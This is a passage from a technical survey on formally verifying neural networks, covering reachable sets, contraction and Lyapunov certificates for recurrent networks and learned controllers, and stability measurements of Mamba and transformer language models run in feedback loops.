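Some researchers who now verify trained networks first studied switched systems. In 2016, Weiming Xiang published stability conditions for switched systems with dwell times, before working on neural networks with Taylor Johnson at Vanderbilt University. In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) cite the paper by Xu and colleagues and two other estimates for delayed networks, and suggest extending this Lyapunov-based work to safety verification.

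Their networks were multilayer perceptrons, in which signals pass only once from input to output. Such a network has no trajectory along which V could fall, so they judged Lyapunov functions unsuitable and computed the set of possible outputs instead.

One method covers the input set with small squares, runs the network at the centre of each, and calculates how far the output can move as the input varies within the square. It was tested on a network with five hidden neurons that predicts the position of a robot arm from its two joint angles. The network was trained on angles between 75° and 105°, but its outputs had to be safe for angles from 60° to 120°. With squares extending 0.05 radians from their centres, the method could not determine whether all outputs were safe. Five thousand random trials found no unsafe output but could not rule one out. With squares extending 0.02 radians from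 their centres, the method proved that all outputs were safe.

With two inputs, this takes only about 700 squares, but the count grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten inputs, dividing each input's range into 27 parts would produce about 200 trillion pieces.

The following year, Xiang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2018) returned to systems that change over time in *Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models*. They fed a perceptron's output back as its next input and used intervals to bound the states it could reach. In one example, they proved that the state of a network with five hidden neurons never exceeded 16 over 50 steps. Another network, with eight hidden neurons, had learned to predict the height of a magnet floating above an electromagnet. Dividing the inputs into 20 parts instead of 5 gave a visibly tighter set, and 200 random trajectories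 stayed inside both sets. These bounds apply to the network's predictions, so a claim about the real magnet would also need a bound on the prediction error.

In *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018) return to switching, with a ReLU network controlling a system that changes between linear modes. They compute the network's possible outputs exactly, as a union of up to 2ⁿ pieces per layer, and use them to bound the system's next state. They again mention the earlier Lyapunov-based estimates.

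The citations show that researchers in the two fields knew of each other's work. The newer method takes up the earlier question of which states a system can reach, but it does not build on the ellipsoid proofs. Johnson's group later developed NNV, a verification tool based on star sets, and he is a general chair of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools.

### Recurrent networks in current tools

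VNN-COMP problems concern a single pass through a network. Each specifies the network, a set of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a contest with 25 benchmarks, in which a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds and splits hard problems into cases. NNV came fifth of seven.

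NNV first runs simulations to look for a violation. If it finds none, it tries a relaxed star set, then a tighter one, and finally the exact method where possible. For larger networks and input sets, it also offers a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

According to their developers, α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT (which came third) all support recurrent networks. An engineer can write a fixed number of recurrent steps as successive layers of an ordinary network and check them in one pass. But more steps make the network deeper, and the errors from each step still accumulate.

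Such a check also leaves out the effect of the network's output on its later inputs. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) addresses this for recurrent networks in a feedback loop. It uses hybrid zonotopes, in which some multipliers can only be −1 or 1, so one hybrid zonotope can represent many separate pieces. The calculation can be exact, or the user can give up some accuracy for speed. Earlier work used star sets for recurrent networks outside a feedback loop, and sparse star sets for larger ones.

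The method can also run backward from a dangerous state to find the inputs and starting states that lead there. This could help an engineer repair a controller, since a forward bound that includes a dangerous state does not show which starting states lead to it. According to the paper, researchers have barely explored backward analysis for recurrent networks.

Signal delay remains hard for these methods because the state of a delayed system is a function over a time interval. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Over- and Under-Approximating Reach Sets for Perturbed Delay Differential Equations*, reduce the computation by following only the boundary of the starting set. They compute one set that contains all reachable states and another that contains only states the system can reach whatever the disturbance does. If the second set includes a dangerous state, the system is unsafe, because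 under every allowed disturbance some starting state leads to that dangerous state.

Following the boundary works only if trajectories from different starting states never merge, which Xue and colleagues ensure by limiting the delay. For the neuron x′ = −x − 2 tanh(x(t−τ)) + w, which initially follows x′ = −x + w, their condition allows delays up to about 0.067. Without the disturbance w, zero is locally stable for delays up to 1.21, so the method covers only a small part of that range.

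### Neural controllers in a feedback loop

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of reachability tools, is the closest thing to a regular test of verified feedback systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for neural controllers, published in July 2026. Four tools were run on 12 benchmarks. The controllers have no memory, but each acts on a vehicle or machine whose state affects the controller's next input, so errors can still accumulate around the loop.

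One of the tools, CORA, follows the states with polynomial zonotopes, a curved version of ordinary zonotopes. These are some of its results:

| Benchmark | Controller's hidden layers | State variables | Period covered | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 5 of 20 neurons | 6 | 5 s | Proved safe | 3 s |
| Unicycle reaching a goal | 1 of 500 | 4 | 10 s | Proved | 8 s |
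| Quadrotor holding its height | 3 of 64 | 12 | 5 s | Proved | 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 2 of 64 | 4 | 6 s | Proved | 412 s |
| Same robot, robust training | 2 of 64 | 4 | 6 s | Proved | 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 | 4 | 40 s | Undecided | 95 s |

Counting variants, the 12 benchmarks contain 23 problems. CORA proved the desired property in 14, found a violation in 7 and left 2 undecided. The violations are as useful as the proofs, because CORA checks each suspicious simulation with a set calculation to rule out rounding errors.

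The docking result resembles the two-neuron example. Simulated trajectories looked stable, but the computed set "explodes over time", so CORA could not determine whether the spacecraft kept to its speed limit. This controller has 512 hidden neurons and had to satisfy the limit for the longest period in the table. The starting region is also large, spanning 36 units in each position coordinate, and the report does not separate the effects of these factors.

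The size of the starting set also mattered for a controller that balances a pole on a cart. CORA proved that the system settles within 8 seconds and stays balanced until 10 seconds, but only with the starting range of each of the four variables reduced to 40% of its original width. The proof therefore covers less than 3% of the volume of starting states in the benchmark.

The two robot controllers show that the choice of training method can make verification much easier. The standard controller was trained on individual states, and CORA had to split the starting set repeatedly to verify it. The robust controller was trained on whole sets of states, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster. An engineer who will need a proof can therefore consider verification when choosing a training method.

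Progress on these problems has slowed. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) recorded speed-ups of up to ten times over the previous year. CORA gave the same 23 answers in 2025 as it would in 2026, and took 423 seconds on the hardest robot problem (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025). Because the benchmarks did not change, the comparison does not show whether the tools can now handle larger networks. Both reports state that verification still cannot handle the very large networks in many real applications.

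The collision-avoidance benchmark combines feedback with switching. Nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the last advice determines which network is used next. The full problem allows the pilot several accelerations at each step. For tools that cannot follow every choice, the organisers permit a test in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer. CORA uses this simplification. Neither test covers every sequence of choices, and even always moving closer may not be the worst case, because a different choice now could lead to worse advice later.

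Verification results can also depend on how a tool models the controller's timing. Most tools model a controller that reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between, while immrax models one that responds continuously. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that this difference led to conflicting results on two benchmarks, the single pendulum and the control of a rigid body's orientation. A safety case that cites a proof from one of these tools has to show which kind of timing the real controller uses.

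## Stability certificates for trained recurrent networks and controllers

Tools such as CORA analyze a controlled system over a fixed period, often a few seconds. A guarantee for all time requires a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function whose conditions have been checked. Engineers obtain certificates for trained systems in two main ways. They can restrict a recurrent network's weights so that training can only produce stable networks, or train a controller and a Lyapunov function together and check the result with a verifier.

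### Contraction from a limit on the weights

A network that evolves in steps is contracting if there are numbers K > 0 and α, with 0 ≤ α < 1, such that any two runs x and z with the same inputs satisfy

|x(k) − z(k)| ≤ Kα^k |x(0) − z(0)|.

Take the network x(k+1) = tanh(Wx(k) + Bu(k)), where u is the input, and let Δ = x − z. Both runs receive the same input, so the arguments of tanh differ by WΔ. The slope of tanh is never above 1, so applying tanh cannot enlarge any entry of this difference. Therefore

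|Δ(k+1)| ≤ |WΔ(k)| ≤ ‖W‖·|Δ(k)|,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. If ‖W‖ < 1, the network is contracting with K = 1 and α = ‖W‖. The two neurons for which interval bounds grew by 27% per step pass this test, since their ‖W‖ is about 0.9.

The test is too strict when neurons work on different scales. Suppose the second neuron drives the first with weight 2, the first drives the second with weight 0.1, and there are no other connections. Then ‖W‖ = 2, although every difference Δ shrinks to a fifth of its size or less in two steps. A weighted sum of squares V = ΔᵀPΔ fixes this. The network contracts if WᵀPW − P is negative definite for some diagonal P with positive entries. P has to be diagonal because tanh acts on each neuron separately. In this example, P = diag(1, 10) meets the condition, and V falls by at least 60% per step.

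### Recurrent equilibrium networks

For fixed weights, this condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) in P. During training, the weights are also unknown, so the product WᵀPW makes the condition nonlinear. Methods that enforce such a condition at every training step have been too slow for large networks.

A single neuron x(k+1) = tanh(wx(k) + bu(k)) shows a way around this. It contracts if |w| < 1, so a programmer can train an unrestricted number θ and set w = θ/√(1 + θ²). Whatever value θ takes, w stays between −1 and 1. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, apply the same idea to whole networks of the form

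x(k+1) = Ax(k) + B₁h(k) + B₂u(k) + b

h(k) = σ(Dh(k) + Cx(k) + Fu(k) + c).

h lists the neurons' outputs, σ is an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, and the other letters are trained weights and biases. Since h appears on both sides of the second equation, the outputs at each step must be in equilibrium with one another. This form includes ordinary deep networks, in which D connects each layer only to the next.

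The second equation has exactly one solution if Λ(D − I) + (D − I)ᵀΛ is negative definite for some positive diagonal matrix Λ. This is the diagonal test for Hopfield networks, with D in place of W. To prove contraction, let Δx, Δh and Δv be the differences between two runs in the states, the neurons' outputs and the neurons' inputs. The slope bound implies that 2ΔhᵀΛ(Δv − Δh) is never negative. If the change in V = ΔxᵀPΔx plus this term is negative, then V falls and the network is contracting.

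Revay and colleagues rearrange the unknowns so that the network contracts whenever one large symmetric matrix H is positive definite. Instead of searching for a suitable H, they set

H = XᵀX + εI,

where X is an unrestricted matrix and ε is a small positive number. This H is positive definite for every X, because zᵀHz = |Xz|² + ε|z|². Ordinary gradient training adjusts X, and a formula converts the blocks of H into network weights. Every network produced along the way satisfies the LMI, so nobody has to run a solver. According to *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021), the same LMI also ensures that the equation for h has a unique solution.

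With 75 state variables and 150 neurons, X has 90,000 entries. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) studies how to reduce the number of state variables without losing the guarantees.

The construction can also limit the network's gain. A gain limit of γ means that if two runs start in the same state, their outputs differ by at most γ times the difference between their input sequences.

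### Conditions for LSTM and GRU networks

Many recurrent networks use gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step to control what it keeps. In a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a forget gate f multiplies the stored state c, an input gate i multiplies new content, and an output gate o multiplies the signal h that feeds back. Without inputs or biases,

c(k+1) = f·c(k) + i·tanh(Uh(k)), where h(k) = o·tanh(c(k)).

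Because |tanh(c)| ≤ |c|, the feedback adds at most i·o·‖U‖·|c|. The stored state therefore shrinks at every step if

f_max + i_max·o_max·‖U‖ < 1,

where each maximum is the largest value the gate can reach for the allowed inputs. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) lists this as a sufficient condition for input-to-state stability (ISS), with inputs and biases in the role of disturbances. The paper gives separate conditions for incremental ISS, which also makes runs from different starting states converge to each other. *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019) points out that engineers can use such a condition to check a trained network or impose it during training. In a network with several layers, it is enough for each layer to satisfy it.

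In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the new state is a weighted average of the old state and new content:

x(k+1) = z·x(k) + (1 − z)·tanh(U(r·x(k))).

If the largest row sum of absolute values in U, multiplied by r_max, is below 1, the new content is smaller than the largest entry of x, and averaging the two brings that entry down. The condition does not include the gate z, so a GRU can satisfy it and still forget very slowly.

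These conditions are conservative. If f_max is 0.95 and the other two gates can reach 0.9, the LSTM condition requires ‖U‖ to be below 0.062, even if the gates never reach their maxima together. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) attributes this conservatism in GRUs to worst-case norms. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes the LSTM condition by considering only states in a set that the network cannot leave. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) derives a condition based on the state's largest entry instead of its Euclidean length and applies it to heating systems.

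### What built-in stability costs

Revay and colleagues tested their networks on vibration data from an F-16 fighter on the ground. A shaker mounted on a wing excited the airframe, and each network had to predict the readings of three accelerometers. They used four experiments for training and three for testing. All networks had about 118,000 parameters, which meant 340 neurons for a plain recurrent network and 170 for an LSTM. The results for the version in which neurons do not form loops within a step were:

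| Guaranteed limit on gain | Largest gain found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| No set limit | 91.0 | 16.2% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |

Contraction alone did not reduce accuracy. The contracting network in the top row had a slightly lower error than the LSTM. An earlier contracting design from the same group had an error of 24%, so a richer set of stable networks helped. Tightening the gain limit to 10, however, nearly doubled the error.

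In return, the network became much less sensitive. When Revay and colleagues searched for small input changes that would disturb the output most, the LSTM amplified the changes they found by a factor of 290 and the plain network by 980. For two of their own gain-limited networks, the factors were 8.6 and 37. Such a search may miss the worst case, so the true maximum gain of a gain-limited network lies between the gain found and the guaranteed limit. At a limit of 10, the gain found is close to the limit.

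A vibrating airframe comes to rest when the shaker stops, so contraction suits this task. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) reports a similar result for GRUs on a benchmark with four water tanks. Enforcing stability slowed training but did not harm accuracy, as long as the modelled system was itself stable. Neither test covers systems that are unstable or have several resting states. In both cases, the researchers were testing their own method.

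Forgetting the starting state is useful in an observer, a program that estimates a system's full state from a few measurements. Revay and colleagues trained a contracting network with 200 neurons to estimate a reacting substance's state at 51 points along a line from one measurement in the middle. The network's error quickly fell to near zero after a wrong initial estimate, while a plain simulation from the same estimate did not converge to the true state. If the observer's one-step error never exceeds ρ, its eventual error is at most 2ρ/(1 − α) times a factor that depends on P, or 20ρ times that factor when α = 0.9.

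### Training a controller and a Lyapunov function together

Built-in contraction is a property of the network, but engineers usually want a guarantee about the machine that the network controls, which they call the plant. Suppose the plant follows

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k).

Without control, the state x grows by 20% per step. Let the controller be u = −a tanh(x), where training can adjust a, and let the candidate Lyapunov function be V = x². The aim is to certify that every trajectory starting with |x| ≤ 6 converges to zero.

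With a = 1, a search for counterexamples finds x = 5.5. The next state is 6.6 − tanh(5.5), or about 5.6, so V rises. Retraining on this counterexample might raise a to 1.5, which moves the next state to 5.1. If a new search finds no counterexample, the candidate goes to a verifier, which must prove that none exists. If the verifier finds a counterexample, training resumes.

In practice, both the controller and V are neural networks, and the counterexample loop often fails without a good starting point. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the basin of attraction before running the loop. They train V to be low at the target and to approach 1 at the edge of the basin. They take training states from both inside and outside the current estimate, because random sampling would mostly miss the basin. For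 a pole balanced on a cart, the final estimate filled less than 1% of the training region. They also enlarge the training region to include trajectories that converge.

On the cart-pole, they tried each stage alone. Controllers from the first stage passed every test on sampled trajectories, but none passed formal verification, so the tests had missed violations of the Lyapunov condition. The counterexample loop alone produced no controller that passed either check. With both stages, every run passed formal verification.

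### Checking the condition over a region

For the plant with a = 1.5, the controller never overshoots zero by more than x from a positive x, which would make V rise. V therefore falls if 1.5 tanh(x) > 0.2x. The verifier has to prove this inequality for 0 < x ≤ 6, and the negative side follows by symmetry.

Interval bounds over the whole range are inconclusive because they allow tanh(x) to be 0 while 0.2x is 1.2. Splitting the range resolves the part from 0.5 to 6. From 0.5 to 3.25, the left side is at least 0.69 and the right side is at most 0.65. From 3.25 to 6, the left side is at least 1.49 and the right side is at most 1.2. But any piece that starts at zero remains inconclusive, however small.

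A linear bound covers the whole range at once. For positive x, tanh is concave, so between 0 and 6 it lies above the straight line joining its values at those two points. Hence tanh(x) ≥ 0.166x, and 1.5 tanh(x) ≥ 0.249x > 0.2x.

The verifier α,β-CROWN applies its linear bounds to expressions that combine the plant, the controller and the Lyapunov function V. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, when the verifier splits a region into boxes, a graphics processor can check tens of thousands of them at once.

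α,β-CROWN can be much faster than older tools. Many earlier studies used dReal, a solver that searches for values satisfying nonlinear conditions or proves that none exist. In the two-stage study by Li and colleagues, dReal took almost 11 hours on a controlled Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables, while α,β-CROWN took 4 seconds. On the other two-variable systems, α,β-CROWN was about 30 to 430 times faster.

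States close to the equilibrium are hard to verify because V hardly changes there, so the bounds have to be very tight. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) describes a change to α,β-CROWN that makes it more likely to split boxes at the equilibrium. The two-stage method instead excludes a small set around the equilibrium and proves that trajectories enter it and stay there, which is weaker than proving convergence to the equilibrium. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) also covers the states near the equilibrium, for an iron ball held up by a magnet. The eigenvalues of the linearised system prove stability near the equilibrium, and dReal checks the Lyapunov condition farther out.

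A falling V also does not prove convergence if a trajectory can leave the checked region. The certified region is therefore usually the set of states in a box where V is below some threshold, and the verifier must also show that trajectories cannot leave the box. The paper on the iron ball finds that V falls on a larger set than the certified region and concludes that the true basin is larger too. The basin may be larger, but this finding does not prove it, because a state in the larger set can move to a place where V rises.

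### Older methods inside the new ones

The sector bound tanh(x) ≥ 0.166x holds only for x up to 6. The usual sector bound for tanh, with limits 0 and 1, would not prove stability here because it allows a controller whose output is always zero, and the plant is unstable without control. With the limits 0.166 and 1, the next state is x times a number between −0.3 and 0.951, so V = x² falls by at least 9% per step.

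*Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (Zhang and Xu, 2023) applies the same approach to linear plants with multilayer controllers. It combines local sector bounds with diagonal multipliers like Λ, a quadratic V and an LMI to find an ellipsoid of starting states that all lead to the equilibrium. Everything except the trained controller comes from the older tradition, including the requirement that V decrease along every trajectory.

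The newer verifiers compute separate bounds for each small box instead of one set for the whole region. They can therefore handle nonlinear plants and let V take almost any shape a network can represent. This matters for systems such as

x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂′ = −x₂,

where every trajectory converges to zero but no polynomial Lyapunov function, quadratic or otherwise, works on the whole plane. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use this system to illustrate an exact method for functions V built from ReLU neurons. Such a V is linear on each of many regions with flat sides. To prove that V is positive, it is enough to check the corners of the regions, and to prove that V falls, the verifier has to deal only with the plant's nonlinearity. In the illustration, a candidate with eight neurons divided the plane into 16 regions, and the method found counterexamples in ten of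 them.

Yarbrough and colleagues also show that checking such functions is co-NP-complete, so a counterexample is quick to confirm, but no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples in every case. They report listing regions over 150 times faster than competing tools, which speeds up the search but does not remove this limit.

Some researchers combine the older quadratic form of the Lyapunov function V with the newer neural form. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds a neural network to a quadratic function. The quadratic part gives V its basic shape, and the network refines it.

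### Training for verifiability

The counterexample loop corrects individual states, but a verifier works with bounds over whole boxes of states. If those bounds are loose, a controller with no counterexamples can still take hours to verify. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train on the bounds themselves in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. Gradient training can tighten these linear bounds because they depend smoothly on the weights. The method splits difficult boxes during training and passes the final set to the verifier.

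For a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane, this reduced verification time from 1.1 hours with the best earlier method to 49 seconds, and the certified region was 16 times larger. Verification took 144 seconds without the boxes from training, so most of the speedup came from the trained controller. Training took 1.5 hours. Li and colleagues report a smaller speedup for the same kind of drone in their 2026 tutorial, where they say certified training can make verification five times faster than the counterexample loop.

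*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also tightens the bounds, using limits on how sharply the network can curve. Each box takes slightly longer to check, but there are far fewer boxes.

### How far verification reaches

The number of state variables limits what verifiers can prove. The percentages below are shares of the box of states that the researchers considered, calculated from the reported volumes.

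| Study | System | State variables | Result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Pendulum, large torque | 2 | Convergence from 88% of the box | 1.8 s |
| | Cart-pole | 4 | Convergence from 8% | 2.7 s |
| | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Convergence from 1% | 49 s |
| | Planar quadrotor that estimates its state | 8 | Convergence from 0.1% | 0.8 hours |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Pendulum, large torque | 2 | Trajectories reach a small set | 3.6 s |
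| | Cart-pole | 4 | Trajectories reach a small set | 21 hours |
| | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Trajectories cannot leave a set | 58 hours |
| | Full quadrotor | 12 | No proof | Not applicable |

The percentages exaggerate the decline because the same proportional cut in side length removes a larger share of the volume in higher dimensions. A six-dimensional region with 1% of the box's volume could be a smaller box with sides 46% as long.

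The two cart-pole results differ partly because Li and colleagues certify a volume about 230 times larger. They also treat time as continuous, so they must bound products of V's slopes and the plant's motion, which is hard to do tightly. For the full quadrotor, more than a million sampled trajectories converged, but longer searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition.

*SCORE* (2026) replaces formal proof with a statistical guarantee based on sampled states. It handled a system with 500 state variables, while methods that combine neural networks with solvers like dReal handled at most two within ten minutes. But the 500-variable system was linear, and an engineer can prove the stability of a linear system of that size exactly by solving a single matrix equation. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method works on nonlinear systems with many state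 variables.

### Errors in the plant model

A certificate applies only to the plant equation given to the verifier. If the true coefficient in the example is 1.3 instead of 1.2, an 8% error, the state 5.5, which lies inside the certified region, moves to 5.65 and keeps growing.

The engineer can guard against this by certifying a range of plants. To cover every coefficient from 1.1 to 1.3, the region has to shrink from |x| ≤ 6 to just under 5. Zhang and Xu certify plants whose matrix entries lie within known intervals. In their most direct test, a solver checks every combination of the intervals' endpoints. With one control signal, there are 64 combinations for two state variables and about a million for four.

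They also give three simpler tests and prove that all three succeed on exactly the same systems, although with four state variables and 64 neurons, one test has 150 unknowns and another has 2,990. Extra unknowns also failed to extend the range of systems proved stable in the seven delay criteria that Xu and Lam compared.

The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues handles disturbances with the same kind of condition as the ellipsoid bound for reachable states, but V need not be quadratic. The proven decrease in V limits how large the disturbances can be. If the proof shows only that V falls by 0.1% per step without disturbances, a disturbance may add no more than 0.1% of the region's threshold to V in one step.

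Mistakes in the set-up can also invalidate a certificate. In 2025, Li and colleagues reported that two earlier methods did not ensure the right control signal at the target, so the target was not an equilibrium and the claimed convergence guarantee was unsound.

A physical limit can also restrict the certified region. In the example, if the motor cannot push harder than 1.5, no controller can bring back a state above 7.5, because the plant pushes it outward by more than 1.5 per step. A better verifier could extend the certificate from 6 toward 7.5, but extending it past 7.5 would require a stronger motor.

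### Long memory and several outcomes

Contraction rules out permanent memory, and so does the LSTM condition in a network without biases. Such a network can keep half of a brief signal for 1,000 steps after the input stops only if the left side of the condition is at least 0.9993. The condition allows this, but training must then keep the left side within 0.0007 of the stability limit.

A network that contracts only within separate regions can still remember a choice permanently. Consider the neuron

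x(k+1) = tanh(2x(k) + u(k)).

It has stable equilibria near 0.96 and −0.96 when there is no input, so it is not contracting as a whole. If x is at least 0.7 and inputs stay between −0.2 and 0.2, the next state is at least tanh(1.2), or 0.83, so the state cannot leave this region. The slope of the update is at most 0.61, so any two runs in the region move at least 39% closer at each step. The region below −0.7 has the same properties.

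Within each region, the neuron's state retains no lasting information except which region it is in. Small inputs cannot change that bit, but a single input of −3 moves every state in the upper region to the lower one. An engineer can therefore certify that the stored bit withstands small noise and can be switched by a deliberate signal.

The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues turns this approach into a test for larger systems. The verifier first proves that trajectories cannot leave a region, then checks that nearby states inside it move closer together. The measure of distance may vary across the region, and the equations for the plant and controller don't need to be smooth.

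A robot that must be able to stop at any of several places needs a certified region for each one. States outside all of these regions have no guarantee, and with more state variables they can make up most of the box. If a supervisor changes the target while the robot is moving, the new certificate applies only if the current state lies in the new target's region. The supervisor can check this by evaluating only the new target's V, and can delay the change until the value falls below the certified threshold. The robot then stays within certified regions however often the target changes, but it reaches a target only if that target stays in force long enough.

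## Measurements on large language models run in loops

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one, and the lengthened text becomes the next input. Generation is therefore a feedback loop, and an agent that acts on its own earlier output adds a wider loop around it.

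Attention, one component of a transformer, has the same form as a Hopfield network's update. The whole transformer does not, so researchers have had to measure whether a language model run in a loop settles, cycles or drifts.

### Attention as one step of a Hopfield network

Modern Hopfield networks use a different energy from Hopfield's original one. Suppose that a network stores the patterns m₁, …, m_N, each a list of numbers as long as the state x. Let

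E(x) = ½|x|² − φ(x), with φ(x) = T log Σᵢ e^(mᵢ·x/T).

The dot product mᵢ·x is large when x resembles mᵢ, and T > 0 sets how sharply the network distinguishes between patterns. The gradient of φ is a weighted average of the patterns:

F(x) = Σᵢ pᵢmᵢ, with pᵢ = e^(mᵢ·x/T) / Σⱼ e^(mⱼ·x/T).

One update replaces x with F(x). Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, gives a short proof that the energy falls. Since φ is convex, its graph lies on or above its tangent at x, so φ(F) ≥ φ(x) + F·(F − x). Substituting this into E gives

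E(F(x)) ≤ E(x) − ½|F(x) − x|².

The energy has a lower limit, so the steps must shrink to zero, which rules out cycles and chaos.

Attention computes the same kind of average. Each token has a query q, and each token in the text so far has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all lists of numbers. The output is Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ, where the formula above gives the weights pᵢ from the dot products q·kᵢ, usually with T = √d for keys with d entries. If the keys and values are the same patterns, the output is F(q).

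With only two patterns, 1 and −1, the update is F(x) = tanh(x/T). At T = 0.5 this is the neuron x(k+1) = tanh(2x(k)), which settles near 0.96 or −0.96. If the keys and values are instead separated, so that the key 1 has the value −1 and the key −1 has the value 1, the update becomes −tanh(2x) and the state keeps alternating between values near 0.96 and −0.96.

### Why a transformer does not descend one energy

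In a trained transformer, keys and values usually differ, as in the oscillating example. Each layer also has its own weights and combines attention with other operations. Even if each layer lowered its own energy, it could raise the next layer's, just as switching between stable modes can make a system unstable. Transformers also have few layers, from 6 to about 100 according to Farid (2026) in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, so statements about long-run behaviour don't apply directly to a single pass.

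During generation, a language model runs the same layers again for each token, and each new token adds a key and a value. This is like adding a pattern to a Hopfield network, which changes its energy function. A decrease in energy at every step would then no longer prove convergence, because each step would use a different energy function.

### Lyapunov exponents

Without an energy function, researchers often estimate how fast small differences grow. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance |δ(0)| apart and are |δ(n)| apart after n steps, the largest Lyapunov exponent is the limit of

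(1/n) log(|δ(n)|/|δ(0)|)

as the starting distance goes to zero and then n goes to infinity. A value of 0.1 means that small differences grow by about 10% per step on average, and a negative value means that they shrink. Chaotic motion, which never repeats, has a positive largest exponent. Vogt (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, computed these exponents for recurrent networks during training and used them to track whether training was stable.

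A negative exponent is a much weaker property than contraction, because it describes only trajectories that start extremely close together. The neuron x(k+1) = tanh(2x(k)) has an exponent of about −1.8 along every trajectory that does not start at zero, but two copies that start at 0.001 and −0.001 end up 1.9 apart.

An estimate from sampled trajectories is even weaker, because it covers only the sampled starting points and a finite number of steps, and averaging can hide a short period in which differences grow sharply. Like the sampled tests that some learned controllers passed before failing verification, such an estimate is not a certificate.

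### State-space models

Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, comes closer to the systems in the theorems. It belongs to a family called state-space models, which carry a state of fixed size from token to token. In one common version, each number h in that state follows

h(t) = A(t)h(t−1) + (1 − A(t))c(t), with A(t) = e^(−aΔ(t)).

Here a is a fixed positive decay rate. The model computes the target c and the time step Δ from the input, and a large Δ makes it forget the old state quickly. Each step averages the old state with the target, so h stays bounded if the targets do.

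In *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) proved that the largest exponent of this recurrence is never positive. They also compared models run at full and reduced numerical precision on a multiple-choice test. With the 16-bit format BF16, average accuracy changed by 0.48 percentage points for Mamba and 0.41 for Pythia, a family of transformers. After fine-tuning, the changes were 0.18 and 0.28. These differences are small, and test accuracy only indirectly measures how far the internal states drift apart.

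A more important limit is that the proof holds Δ and the other input-dependent quantities fixed, as Humphries and Midgley (2026) point out in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*. In use, a different input changes Δ, so two runs lose past information at different rates.

Humphries and Midgley prove a bound that allows for this. If the two values of Δ differ by at most a factor of e^ρ, then A changes by at most (e^ρ − 1)(1 − A). The new error at each step is thus proportional to 1 − A, which is also the fraction of the old error that the step removes, so errors cannot pile up. Two runs from the same start between −M and M stay within

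η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

of each other at every length, where η is the largest change in the targets and M limits their size in the perturbed run. With M = 1, unchanged targets and values of Δ that differ by up to 10%, the gap never exceeds 0.2. Some pairs of runs come arbitrarily close to 0.095, so the bound is reasonably tight for one number in the state.

The certified bound on sensitivity becomes very loose for a whole block of the model. Humphries and Midgley trained two small models, each with two Mamba blocks, on one day of stock-market order data. The bound for a block was about 300,000 to 3.2 million times the largest sensitivity that a gradient-based search found. Most of the gap came from assuming the worst case at every stage. When they instead used the values that occurred along a known input, the bound was at most 12.7 times the search result, but it covered only small changes around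 that input.

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) presents state-space models as a way to use stability analysis to ensure "bounded, reliable outputs". The theorem by Humphries and Midgley supports "bounded" but not "reliable", since a bounded state can still produce wrong text. The theorem also treats the input as given, so it does not cover the loop in text generation, where a change in a model's output changes its later inputs.

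### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same layers, with the same weights, to its hidden state several times before it produces a token. The state may therefore approach an equilibrium, which this literature calls a fixed point.

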